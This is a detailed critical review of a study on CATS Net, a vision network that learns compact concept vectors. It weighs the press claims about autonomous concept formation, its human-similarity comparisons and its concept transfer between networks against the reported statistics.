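The same problem affects the CIFAR-100 experiments. The withheld category is new to the two modules but not necessarily to the backbone. When it is "orange" or "lion", ResNet50 has already trained on labelled photographs of it, because ImageNet-1k includes both categories. These tests can show that a vector carries information between networks, but not that a network formed the concept of a lion from scratch.

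Some prior training is reasonable in a model of human learning, because evolution and months of looking have already shaped a child's visual system by the time the child learns the word "dog". But that process doesn't include training on the correct names of 1,000 kinds of thing.

### Who decided what counts as a concept?

Each of the 30 ImageNet-1k networks produced 1,000 concept vectors, one for every category on the list, although Xinhua also reported that CATS Net can "autonomously generate a vast array of new concepts". The network could not add a category, merge two or drop one that made no sense. If someone had relabelled half the lifeboats and half the teapots as a single category, training would have searched for a vector for that mixture too.

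Choosing the groups is a large part of forming a concept, because the same examples usually fit several groupings. In *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on how monkeys sort pictures, Wang (2026) describes a learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be "bird versus fish", but "pink versus grey" and "flies versus swims" fit just as well. Learning which group a penguin belongs to would distinguish two of these rules, because it goes with the flamingo under "bird versus fish" and with the tuna under "flies versus swims". CATS Net gets hundreds of labelled examples of each category, which exclude the groupings that people did not intend, so it never has to choose between such rules without help.

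Labels also carry distinctions that looking alone may not reveal. Wang reports that monkeys generalise many visual rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but fail on rules that depend on human culture. In this respect they behave more like networks trained only on images than like people. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, which records distinctions that English speakers have found worth naming. CATS Net receives no words during its main training, but people's vocabulary still influences it because the photographs are sorted into these categories.

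A test with random vectors is the closest the study comes to showing concepts that the network wasn't asked to form. Guo and colleagues took 1,000 random points from a trained concept space and counted how often each point made the network answer "yes" to each category. The "yes" answers fell on a narrower range of categories than in a random baseline, so even arbitrary points tend to act as selective detectors. The result is intriguing, but it would support the press claim better if some of these points picked out groups that people had no label for but could recognise as sensible. The measure records only how narrow the selection is, so a point that accepts three unrelated categories scores as well as one that accepts three kinds of small boat.

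The paper's diagram calls the trained vectors "self-generated", which is still fair if it refers only to the 20 numbers in each vector. The network isn't given the numbers for a lifeboat or the features that matter, only feedback on whether each answer was right. The labels also contain no information about which categories resemble each other, since every wrong category is marked "no". Any order in the distances between vectors must therefore come from the pictures, the backbone and the training.

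Children get feedback of this kind too. When a child points at a fox and calls it a dog, a parent may say "no, that's a fox", and the child has to work out how the two differ. CATS Net is therefore a reasonable model of how a learner finds a compact code for a category that other people already use, although it trains on far more examples than a child needs.

CATS Net differs from a child before the feedback starts. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human* (2025) describes infants as sorting what they see into coarse categories by appearance before they have language. A child who hears "dog" for the first time may well already have a rough group of dog-like things to attach the word to. CATS Net has no stage at which it forms such a group without feedback on what belongs in it.

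### What "abstract" means

"Abstraction" in the CA module's name means compressing many photographs of a category into 20 numbers, which is much less than BOL News' headline about "abstract thought" suggests.

Researchers in this field also use "abstract" for categories that are more general than others. In *Can Abstract Categories Be Represented by Shared Features in Concept Bottleneck Models?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the abstract categories are four everyday classes that together cover twelve narrower ImageNet classes, as "dog" covers its breeds. That paper's model identifies them through a layer of shared, readable features. CATS Net gets little practice with such general categories from ImageNet-1k, which has classes for dog breeds but none for "dog".

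Guo and colleagues say that CATS Net is mainly limited to concrete concepts that people can identify by sight. They name abstract concepts such as "justice" and "freedom" as harder cases, because these have no bounded physical object and people differ widely over what they cover. In exploratory analyses, the concept vectors did correlate with some non-visual dimensions of meaning, such as emotion and time. But the items in those analyses were still visible objects, and a vector that reflects how people feel about a snake is very different from a concept of fear.

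Some evidence suggests that such ideas need a different kind of learning, not just more pictures. In *Verbal Symbols Support Concrete but Enable Abstract Concept Formation*, Dobler, Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller (2024) simulated concrete and abstract concepts in a network whose layers stand for areas of the human cortex. Freie Universität Berlin's summary of the work, *New paper*, explains the difference with dogs and democracy. Poodles, huskies and chihuahuas all share some features. Raising a hand in a poll, voting directly on an issue and voting for a representative are all democratic, but they overlap only in pairs. The two kinds of vote use the same hand movement, while the poll and the direct vote both express an opinion on an issue.

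The researchers built this difference into the input. Every example of a concrete concept activated a shared set of model neurons, while the examples of an abstract concept only partially overlapped in the neurons they activated. The network learned without an error signal. Its learning rule strengthened connections between neurons that fired together and weakened connections between neurons that fired at different times. In one condition, the network received only the visual and motor patterns of each example. In the other, it also received a spoken word, which was the same for every example of a concept.

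The network formed lasting circuits for concrete concepts even without a word. Until a shared word linked the examples, its circuits for abstract concepts were only weakly connected, and their activity died away quickly. In a later modelling study, *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?*, activity before the network learned any words lasted about 6 to 7.5 simulation steps for concrete concepts and 4 for abstract ones. Part of the result follows from the set-up, since a rule that links neurons firing together can be expected to form weaker circuits when no neurons fire for every example. How well the result applies to people depends on whether examples of real abstract concepts overlap in the patchy way the researchers assumed.

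The concept vector in CATS Net does much the same job as the word in Dobler and colleagues' network, where the word is a constant signal that accompanies every example of a concept, however much the examples differ. Every photograph of a lifeboat that counts as a "yes" arrives together with the lifeboat vector, and training adjusts that vector. So although its input is visual, CATS Net resembles the condition with words more than the one without. An experiment could build on this by giving CATS Net a category whose examples overlap only in pairs and checking whether one vector can represent the whole category.

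### Categories without labels

Better evidence that a network forms concepts by itself would come from training in which no person sorts the examples. Self-supervised learning, which is now a standard way to train image networks, works like this. The system makes its own questions and answers from unlabelled data. In one common form, contrastive learning, it takes a photograph *a*, makes an altered copy *a*′ by cropping it or changing its colours, and compares both with other photographs *b*. A typical error is

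*L* = −log [ *e*^(*s*(*a*, *a*′)/*τ*) / ( *e*^(*s*(*a*, *a*′)/*τ*) + Σ_b *e*^(*s*(*a*, *b*)/*τ*) ) ]

where *s* measures how similar the network's vectors for two pictures are, and *τ* sets how sharply differences count. This is the same cross-entropy that CATS Net uses, applied to a different question: which of these pictures came from the same original as *a*? The computer made the copy, so it knows the answer without asking anyone.

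The formula contains no categories, and it even pushes photographs of two different dogs apart, yet they tend to end up fairly close together. Cropping and recolouring destroy superficial clues, so the network has to rely on shapes and textures that survive the changes, and two dogs share many of these. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human* compares deep neural networks with people's judgements of how similar objects are. The self-supervised networks, especially those trained contrastively, formed coarse groups that agree modestly with human categories without using any labels, though training with labels might produce a closer match.

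Even when photographs have no labels, a person has usually chosen what to photograph. Video from cameras on infants' heads removes much of that selection. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained self-supervised networks on such footage, and on videos centred on objects, while imitating the way a baby's eyesight develops. The training moved from greyscale to colour and from blurred to sharp pictures, and it kept the frames in their natural order. Networks trained with these features combined recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given standard self-supervised training, both on material like the training videos and on unfamiliar material. Testing object recognition still requires labels, but they are used to score the network after it has learned to see.

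Networks can learn rules as well as objects through self-supervised training. Zhang's *Mental bootstrapping enables human-level concept learning in self-supervised deep models* describes networks that practise on simplified visual reasoning problems before moving to the full ones. They matched or exceeded human accuracy across 12 datasets, which included tests of learning from few examples and of solving unfamiliar problems. However, the simplified problems contain structured hints about the concept, so the researchers supply knowledge through their choice of exercises instead of through labels.

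Other researchers have built systems that do learn from sight and sound. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes several ways to train a system on the match between the two instead of on labels, such as having it decide whether a soundtrack belongs to a video or predict the sound of silent footage. Most of these systems summarise a whole clip as one vector for the picture and another for the sound, and these vectors capture what happens but not when.

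*LeAVJEPA* (2026) shows in more detail how such learning can work. The system takes two 8-second excerpts from a 10-second clip and turns each, picture and sound together, into a vector. The average of the two is the target:

*z̄* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / 2

It then processes the clip with the sound removed, and again with the picture removed, and training pulls both resulting vectors towards *z̄*. The network doesn't have to reconstruct the missing sound or picture. If the clip shows a barking dog, the sound alone and the picture alone must produce nearly the same vector, so training favours the information that the two share. The trained network's attention, a measure of which parts of the input it draws on, concentrates on the object that makes the sound, although training included no labels for that object's location.

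*Improving Sound Source Localization with Joint Slot Attention on Image and Audio* (2025) pursues the same goal by splitting both image and sound features into a part that belongs to the source and a part that doesn't. It uses only the source parts in the contrastive comparison, so that background scenery and noise don't interfere with the matching.

None of this gives a network what CATS Net has, a short vector for "dog" that a researcher can take out, store and use to reconfigure a classifier. Combining the two approaches would test the stronger claims. The easiest step would be to replace ResNet50 with a backbone trained without labels, ideally on infants' video, and measure how far the yes/no accuracy falls. People would still choose the categories, but the features would no longer come from training on labels.

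A more ambitious version would drop the categories too. Each short video clip could have its own concept vector, and the correct answer would be "yes" for frames from that clip and "no" for frames from any other. If the vectors for clips of different dogs then gathered in one region, and a single vector from that region also worked for dogs in new clips, the network would have found the category without anyone labeling it. Adding the soundtrack would extend the test to hearing, since the same vector would have to give the right answer for both the sight of the dog and its bark.

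## Are its concepts organised like people's?

Training never rewards CATS Net for putting the lifeboat vector near the canoe vector, since every wrong category gets the same "no". Guo and colleagues still found some order in the concept space, and part of it resembles how people organise concepts. The resemblance is real but weak, and much weaker in any single network than in the average of 30.

### What points in the space respond to

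The researchers probed a trained network with 20 vectors, each with a 1 in one position and zeros in the other 19. Using WordNet, they sorted the ImageNet-1k categories into five broad groups: mammals, other animals, "instrumentalities" (things that serve a purpose, such as tools and vehicles), other artefacts, and everything else. Then they counted the "yes" answers that each vector produced on the 50,000 validation photographs. Before training, the "yes" answers were not skewed towards any group. After training, they were skewed towards mammals for some vectors and towards instrumentalities for others, at least in the one randomly chosen network shown in the published chart.

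It is tempting to conclude that one of the 20 numbers stands for "mammal", but the design gives no reason to expect this. The CA module starts by multiplying the concept vector *c* by a table of weights *W*. For any rotation *R* of the space,

*Wc* = (*WR*⁻¹)(*Rc*)

so a network with rotated vectors and counter-rotated weights would give exactly the same answers, although each of its 20 numbers would mean something different. Only the training noise, which shifts each number separately, treats the axes as special, and its influence is probably slight. The 20 simple vectors are better seen as 20 more sample points from the space.

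To describe such points in general, the researchers use a measure they call functional entropy. Let *c*ᵢ be the number of "yes" answers that a vector produces for category *i*. Then

*p*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ  and  *e* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Suppose there are four categories, and a vector produces 40 "yes" answers for lifeboats, 10 for canoes and none for apples or pears. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.50. A vector with 25 "yes" answers for each category has an entropy of 1.39. Raising *e* (2.718) to the power of the entropy gives roughly the number of categories a vector selects, which is 1.6 for the first vector and 4 for the second. With 1,000 categories, the maximum entropy is 6.91.

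A concept vector can be accurate and still have high entropy. For example, a lifeboat vector might accept 48 of the 50 photographs of lifeboats, along with 2,000 photographs spread evenly over the other categories. Its yes/no accuracy would be 96 per cent, but its entropy would be 6.86, almost the maximum.

On this measure, random points from the trained concept space beat a random baseline, but that baseline was easy to beat. According to the figure's legend, it came from the parameter space of the TS module, which apparently means random settings of that module's weights. A module with random weights has learned nothing about categories, so the comparison shows that training gave the concept space some structure, but not that the structure is like people's.

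### Neighbours on the map

The researchers trained a network on the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and grouped its concept vectors by hierarchical clustering, which joins the two closest vectors, then repeatedly joins the next closest pair of vectors or groups until all the vectors belong to one hierarchy. People, animals, trees, fruit, furniture and vehicles each formed clusters.

Other concepts are neighbours more because of how the things look or where they appear than because of what they are. Snakes lie near worms, which have a similar shape. Sweet peppers lie near sunflowers because of their colour, and mushrooms near snails because their photographs have similar backgrounds. Palm trees, clouds and the sea are close together because they appear in the same scenes, as do tulips and butterflies. This is to be expected from the training, because a concept vector can encode anything that reliably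 separates one category's photographs from the rest, including background features such as grass.

It is easy to read too much into the odd links, though. Each time the clustering joins two groups, the researchers draw a line between their closest members. Joining 100 categories into one tree takes 99 steps, so the map has 99 lines however far apart the groups are, and some may connect unrelated clusters. The evidence for the tidy clusters also consists only of examples. CIFAR-100 already groups its categories into 20 superclasses, such as trees and household furniture, and a score for how well the clusters recover them would have been more informative than the map.

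### Comparing two sets of distances

Guo and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the network with people. RSA tests whether pairs of objects that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other. It doesn't require matching the individual numbers in the two systems, which would be difficult because a concept vector has 20 unnamed numbers, while a description of human knowledge may have 49 or 65 with quite different meanings.

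Here is an invented example with three objects. People rated how different each pair is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Distance in the network | Rank | People's rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and pear | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pear and bus | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Apple and bus | 0.9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The three distances form the network's dissimilarity matrix, and the three ratings form people's. Both put apple and pear closest, but they disagree on the order of the other two pairs. Spearman's rank correlation turns this into a number, using the difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair and the number of pairs *n*:

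*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The two systems don't have to share a scale, because only the ranks are compared.

The comparison covered 332 objects that appear in both ImageNet-1k and the THINGS database, which makes 54,946 pairs. The distance between two vectors was 1 minus their correlation. Each object takes part in 331 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would greatly overstate the significance of a match. For the main results, the researchers used a Mantel test, which shuffles the objects' names in one distance matrix many times and checks how often the shuffled matrix matches the other one as well as the original did.

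### Where the human descriptions come from

SPOSE49, one of the two descriptions the researchers used, comes from a game of odd one out. A participant sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the others. The 1,854 objects in THINGS allow 1.06 billion such triplets, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. *How the mind sees the world* reports that Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million answers, equal to about 0.14 per cent of the number of possible triplets, from around 5,000 people online.

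The method, which *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced, gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and uses the lists to predict people's choices. In the notation of *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), the probability that someone picks *k* from the objects *i*, *j* and *k* is

*P*(*k*) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

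where *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Suppose there are just two dimensions, which turn out to mean "food" and "vehicle", and the lists are (2, 0) for an apple, (1, 0) for a pear and (0, 2) for a bus. The products are 2 for apple and pear and 0 for the other pairs, so the model predicts that 79 per cent of people will pick the bus. Fitting starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to match the recorded choices, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible to zero. Of the 90 dimensions that the model started with, 49 remained, and people could put names to them, such as "colourful" or "animal-related".

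The number of dimensions in SPOSE49 depends on the data and the method. When the THINGS dataset grew to 4.7 million answers, the same method produced 66 dimensions. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes another method that needs only 35 for the larger set and predicts new choices almost as well (63.97 against 64.12 per cent). Within SPOSE49, any one object is described mostly by 6 to 11 dimensions, according to *VICE* (2022). The number of dimensions matters little for RSA, which uses only the distances between objects.

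Binder65 describes words by 65 aspects of experience, which Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) chose in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* because the brain probably has distinguishable systems for them. About half concern the senses and movement, such as colour, loudness, taste and the use of the hands. The others cover space, time, cause, social life, emotion, drives and attention. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,743 people rated 535 English words on these aspects, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). Each session covered one word, and after discarding careless sessions the researchers had about 29 sets of ratings per word. The average ratings separated categories such as animals and tools much better than vectors computed from text did.

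### How close is the match?

| Compared with | Average of 30 networks | Single networks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SPOSE49 | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Binder65 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

The researchers averaged the 30 networks' dissimilarity matrices, then correlated the result with the human matrix. If the distances follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.29 means that, for two pairs of objects chosen at random, the averaged networks and SPOSE49 agree on which pair is more alike about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A single network agrees with SPOSE49 about 52 per cent of the time, and with Binder65 about 51 per cent.

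The correlations for single networks are small, but they are consistently positive across the 30 networks, so they are not due to chance. The averaged networks' correlation of 0.29 with SPOSE49 is respectable by comparison with the correlation between SPOSE49 and Binder65, which seems to be the 0.24 printed on the same chart. In a separate comparison, apparently over the categories of CIFAR-100, the distances between the learned vectors correlated at 0.24 with the distances between word vectors, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 0.37.

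The 332-object comparison does not include the same figure for the features of ResNet50, the backbone. Those features already place similar-looking things close together, so without that figure it is hard to tell whether CATS Net made their arrangement more human-like, less human-like or neither.

Averaging raises the correlation because each network's distances are a mixture of something that all the networks share and something peculiar to that network. The peculiar parts point in different directions and cancel out, as errors do when one averages many people's guesses of the number of sweets in a jar. If *n* networks have matrices that correlate with each other at *r̄*, then averaging them multiplies their correlation with people by about

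√[*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r̄*)]

The factor would be 1 if the 30 networks were identical and 5.5 if they had almost nothing in common. The observed factors are about 4.5 for SPOSE49 and 4 for Binder65, which suggests that the matrices of two CATS Nets trained on ImageNet-1k correlate at only about 0.02 or 0.03. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but the true value is unlikely to be large.

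Networks can differ this much because the yes/no task only loosely constrains where the concept vectors lie relative to one another. Stretching the concept space in one direction and shrinking the corresponding weights changes the distances between vectors but leaves every answer the same. The training noise does, however, prevent the vectors from crowding together. Guo and colleagues write that CATS Net "generated a concept space similar to human conceptual organization", which describes a tendency across 30 networks much better than the concept space of any single network.

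The researchers also found that 14 of the 30 networks arranged the 95 objects from the brain-scan study in a similar way, and that these "high-consensus" networks matched Binder65 better than the other 16, by 0.11. They suggest that artificial and biological systems converge on similar solutions. A simpler explanation would produce the same result. If a network's arrangement is close to the others', less of it is unique to that network, so it will better match anything that resembles the shared part. All 30 networks also have the same backbone and the same labels, which is a strong reason to expect them to converge, regardless of biology.

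### Are the Binder65 values human?

A further problem with the Binder65 figures is that Guo and colleagues computed the values from word vectors instead of using human ratings. They did this because human ratings exist for only 535 words, and many ImageNet objects are not among them. A snake's value for "fearful", for example, is the correlation between the word vectors for "snake" and "fearful".

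All 65 values for a snake are derived from a single word vector, so they can't contain anything that isn't already in the text. This makes the test a second comparison with word vectors, using 65 chosen words, rather than an independent test against human experience. The shortcut is reasonable, since word vectors reflect a good deal of what people know about objects, but it loses the advantage of the ratings by Binder and colleagues, which were designed as an alternative to text-derived vectors.

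This weakens the claim that the concept vectors reflect non-visual dimensions of meaning such as emotion and time. That claim rests on comparing 11 groups of Binder65 dimensions with the networks' vectors for the brain-scan objects. Because of how the researchers computed the values, a match with "emotion" shows that the network's distances resemble the way object names relate to emotion words in text.

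Real ratings would not fully solve the problem. Binder's raters found animals more frightening and more surprising than tools or plants. About a third of the 95 objects are animals and the rest are artefacts, so a network that separated the two by appearance alone would also match the emotion ratings. A better test would use only animals and measure whether the vectors separate the frightening ones from the harmless ones more than their appearance explains. The real ratings cover 535 words, including 30 animals, which would allow at least a small version of this test.

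### Testing the "best match"

The researchers also tried to label the 20 numbers in a concept vector. For each SPOSE49 dimension, such as "metal/tool", they calculated its correlation with each of a network's 20 numbers across 334 objects and kept the highest. They counted a correlation above 0.107 as significant and highlighted four dimensions for which nearly all the networks passed that threshold.

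| SPOSE49 dimension | Average best match | Networks above 0.107 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal/tool | 0.274 | 30 of 30 |
| Furniture | 0.189 | 30 of 30 |
| Long/thin | 0.177 | 29 of 30 |
| Food | 0.176 | 28 of 30 |
| Expected by chance | about 0.10 | about 12 of 30 |

The last row is a calculation of what meaningless numbers would achieve. The threshold of 0.107 is right for one correlation, which would exceed it in the positive direction by chance 2.5 per cent of the time. The best of 20 has 20 chances to do so. If the 20 numbers are independent and only positive matches count, the probability that at least one exceeds the threshold is

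1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

A chance correlation over 334 objects typically has a size of about 0.055, and the largest of 20 such values averages about 1.87 times that, or 0.10.

So passing the threshold means much less than it appears to, but there is still an effect. All four averages are well above 0.10, and 28 to 30 of the 30 networks passed, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The four were selected from 49, so they are presumably among the better ones, but lucky selection can't explain results this consistent across 30 networks.

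The correlations are still too weak to justify labels such as "food". A correlation of 0.274 accounts for 7.5 per cent of the variation in how metallic and tool-like the objects are, and 0.176 accounts for 3 per cent. Testing one number at a time is also a poor method, because the axes of the concept space are arbitrary. Information about food may be spread across all 20 numbers, and the best single number would then miss most of it. Predicting each SPOSE49 dimension from all 20 numbers together, and checking the predictions on objects left out of the fit, would show how much of this information the vectors contain.

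### What happens when people's judgements are part of the training

Other researchers have measured where networks trained on labels differ from people, and how far training can reduce the differences. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) presented a method called AligNet in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They started with SigLIP, a large network trained on pictures and captions, and adjusted its picture vectors to predict the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Its accuracy rose from 44 to 62 per cent. Because people disagree on some choices, no model can exceed about 67 per cent.

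The researchers then used this adjusted network as a teacher. They sorted ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's vectors and drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher estimated the probability that each photograph was the odd one out, and several other image networks learned to reproduce these probabilities. This takes several orders of magnitude less computing than retraining the networks from scratch, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025).

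For the test, 473 people made new odd-one-out choices at three levels of difference. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks chose the same picture as most people, where guessing would score 33%.

| Pictures in the triplet | Networks before AligNet | After AligNet | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36 to 57 | 66 to 69 | 62 |
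| All from the same category | 46 to 63 | 59 to 63 | 66 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70 to 94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The networks can score higher than a person because the majority choice is steadier than any individual's.

The 36 per cent figure is the most relevant to CATS Net because it comes from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, as ResNet50 was. Such networks are excellent at telling which two of three pictures share a category, and some agree with the majority more often than individual people do. But when all three pictures came from different categories, this network was barely better than guessing at which two belong together. Learning to tell 1,000 categories apart teaches a network hardly anything about which of them are alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that a network's architecture makes little difference to how well it agrees with people, so ResNet50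 very likely has the same weakness.

They also found a link like the one between mushrooms and snails on the CIFAR-100 map. Before AligNet, the label-trained network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards closer to other animals. The new arrangement also helped the networks classify pictures when they were given a single labelled example of each category, improving results in 32 of 40 tests.

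AligNet's networks were trained on human judgements of similarity and CATS Net was not, so AligNet's high scores aren't direct evidence against CATS Net. Any human-like order in CATS Net's concept vectors is a by-product of sorting photographs, which makes even a weak match interesting. But Spearman correlations over 332 objects are hard to compare with percentages of odd-one-out choices. The odd-one-out test could also be applied to the concept vectors, by picking from any three objects the one whose vector lies farthest from the other two and comparing that choice with people's. Running this test on single networks and on ResNet50's features would show how much of the human order each CATS Net has and how much of that comes from ResNet50.

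## Can a concept be passed from one network to another, or from people to a network?

CATS Nets that start from different random values arrange their concepts differently, so one network can't use another's "apple" vector until it is converted. Guo and colleagues built a translation module to do this, and used it to give a network a concept it had never learned. They also tried vectors based on how people use words or on people's judgements of which objects are alike.

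### The teacher and the student

The main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. A teacher network learns all 100 categories. A student network learns 99 and sees no pictures of the remaining one, for example apples. The two networks train separately, from different random starts.

The translation module is a third network. It receives the 20 numbers of a teacher vector and outputs 20 numbers that should match the student's vector for the same category. It can only learn from categories that both networks know, and one vector for each would give it just 99 examples. The researchers therefore use the few-picture procedure to give the teacher another 96 vectors for every category. This makes 97 per category, or 9,603 for the 99 shared ones. All 97 "pear" vectors have the same target, the student's single "pear" vector *s*, and training reduces the average squared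 difference

*E* = (1/20) Σₘ (*f*(*t*)ₘ − *s*ₘ)²

where *f*(*t*) is the translation of the teacher vector *t*. Because 97 different vectors must land on the same spot, the module learns to ignore the accidental differences between them.

The teacher's "apple" vector then goes through the module, and the student uses the result to judge pictures. None of the student's weights change. Guo and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of networks, each with a different missing category. The students' average yes/no accuracy was 0.729, with a standard deviation of 0.078. That average is 29 standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so luck can't explain it. But a network would be hard to use if it were this inaccurate on all its concepts. If its errors were split evenly between false "yes" and false "no" answers, it would answer "yes" to about 27 of the 99 wrong concepts for each picture.

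### What a student needs to know to score 0.73

The yes/no test is as lenient here as it was with dog breeds, so a student could reach this score while knowing very little about apples. CIFAR-100 has 45 categories of animals other than people. Suppose the translated vector conveys a single fact, whether the missing category is an animal, and the student uses it perfectly. Suppose also that half the test pictures belong to the missing category and the rest come evenly from the other 99, since the article doesn't give the mix. If the missing category is "lion", the student accepts every animal. It is then right about all the lions and about pictures from the 55 categories that aren't animals:

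(1 + 55/99) / 2 ≈ 0.78

If the missing category is "apple", the student accepts everything except animals, so it correctly rejects only 45 of the 99 wrong categories:

(1 + 45/99) / 2 ≈ 0.73

The average over all 100 categories is 0.75, slightly more than the students achieved. A student that knew only the superclass would score much higher. For example, apples share the superclass "fruit and vegetables" with four other categories, and a student that accepted all five and nothing else would score (1 + 95/99) / 2 ≈ 0.98.

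The real students surely don't work from one clean fact. Their vectors probably carry finer information, which the students use imperfectly. An average of 0.73 is consistent with both cases, but a test in which every wrong picture is closely related to the right one could tell them apart.

The student might also do just as well with a vector it already has. If its "pear" vector accepted 60 per cent of apples and 10 per cent of all other pictures, using it in place of an "apple" vector would score (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75. Guo and colleagues compare the transferred vectors only with the chance level of 0.5, so their article doesn't show that translation works better than reusing the vector for a similar concept. A module trained towards 99 fixed targets may well respond to an unfamiliar vector with something close to one of those targets, or a blend of several. An easy test would be to take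 each missing category, find the known category closest to it in the teacher's concept space, and give the student its own vector for that known category.

*Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (Chen, Guo and Yu, 2023) reports the same experiment on SEA-net, a forerunner of CATS Net with a smaller backbone, but with a different control. The student was given random vectors from the range of its own vectors. This control can show whether the content of the vector matters at all, but a random vector is a much weaker comparison than the vector for pears.

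In the same work, Chen and colleagues took a network trained on 99 categories, froze its weights, and learned a vector for the missing category directly from pictures. For some categories, including bee, flatfish, keyboard and worm, accuracy was significantly lower than when the network had been trained on them from the start. Categories with lower accuracy in this test also tended to have lower accuracy with translated vectors. Part of the loss therefore probably comes from the student rather than the translation, because no vector can bring out a distinction that none of the student's 99 categories required. The size of this part is unknown for CATS Net, because Guo and colleagues report neither the teacher's accuracy on the missing category nor that of a student taught directly.

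The difficult categories tended to lie at the edge of SEA-net's concept map. Chen and colleagues compare them to the "grounding kernel" of a dictionary, a small set of words that can be used to define the rest. They suggest that a network would need to learn such categories from pictures first, and could then learn others by communication.

### What the translator has to learn

Translating concepts between the teacher and student networks requires knowing which vector in each network stands for the same category, such as pears. These pairs come from the CIFAR-100 labels for 99 categories, not from either network.

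The translator is also large for a go-between. With ten hidden layers of 500 units, it has about

20 × 500 + 9 × 500² + 500 × 20 = 2,270,000

weights, compared with about 470,000 in the student's CA and TS modules together. (One passage in the Methods counts 11 hidden layers, which would add another 250,000.) Its targets amount to only 99 × 20 = 1,980 numbers, so it could easily memorise them. To discourage this, the researchers use dropout, which switches off a random 30 per cent of the hidden units at each training step.

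A much smaller translator might do the job, as the formula for the one-layer variant of CATS Net suggests. In compact form, that variant's score for a picture is

*c*ᵀ*Px*

with concept vector *c*, shared table *P* and features *x*. Suppose the teacher and the student have learned to give every picture the same score for pears. Both use the same backbone, so *x* is the same for both, and therefore

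*t*ᵀ*P*_teacher = *s*ᵀ*P*_student

Solving this for the student's vector gives

*s* = (*P*_student *P*_studentᵀ)⁻¹ *P*_student *P*_teacherᵀ *t* = *At*

The table *A* has 400 numbers and is the same for every concept. On this account, the two "pear" vectors describe the same detector in different coordinates, as two maps with different grids can describe the same town. The 99 matched pairs are enough to estimate *A*, which can then convert the "apple" vector. If recognizing apples depends on a mixture of features that the student lacks, the result is only approximate.

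The full networks have three layers, which may make this relation nonlinear, so a single table may not be enough for them. Guo and colleagues don't report trying one. Simple maps have worked elsewhere. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes connecting one network's encoder, which turns inputs into features, to another network's classifier without further training. The method uses linear and closely related maps estimated from matched examples, and the tests include CIFAR-100.

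Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.35 between distances in the teacher's concept space and those in the student's, and take it as evidence of a shared structure that communication can build on. But in the derivation, *A* can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so two networks could exchange concepts perfectly even if their distances did not match.

The figure of 0.35 is also inconsistent with the test reported beside it. A *t*-value of 3.83 over 100 pairs implies that the correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.91. Correlations can only range from −1 to 1, so a spread that large would require about two thirds of the teacher–student pairs to agree almost perfectly and the rest to be almost exact opposites. That is not believable, so one of the numbers must be wrong or refer to something else.

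Measurements inside the translator hint that 0.35 is roughly right. Guo and colleagues compared the distances between concepts as they enter the translator with the distances at each later layer. On average over the 100 translators, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.29 at the output. They interpret the fall as controlled compression of information. A working translator should also produce this fall, because its output is supposed to resemble the student's space and so should agree with the teacher's only as well as the student's does.

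If the typical value is near 0.3, networks trained on CIFAR-100 agree far better than the 30 ImageNet networks, whose typical value is 0.02 or 0.03, judging from the effect of averaging. Longer training may be one reason. Chen and colleagues trained SEA-net on CIFAR-100 for 2,000 epochs, while CATS Net was trained on ImageNet-1k for five, and short training preserves more of the random starting positions.

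### Vectors from words and from human judgements

People can pass a concept to a network without a translator if the network trains on human word vectors from the start. Guo and colleagues trained a network on 99 CIFAR-100 categories, using fixed word vectors of the category names, again compressed to 20 numbers. They then entered the vector for the remaining category's name. The network had received neither this vector nor any picture of the category in training, yet its accuracy averaged 0.747 over 100 runs.

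They repeated the test with SPOSE49, the description based on odd-one-out choices. They drew 100 categories at random from the 1,854 in THINGS and held out a different category in each run.

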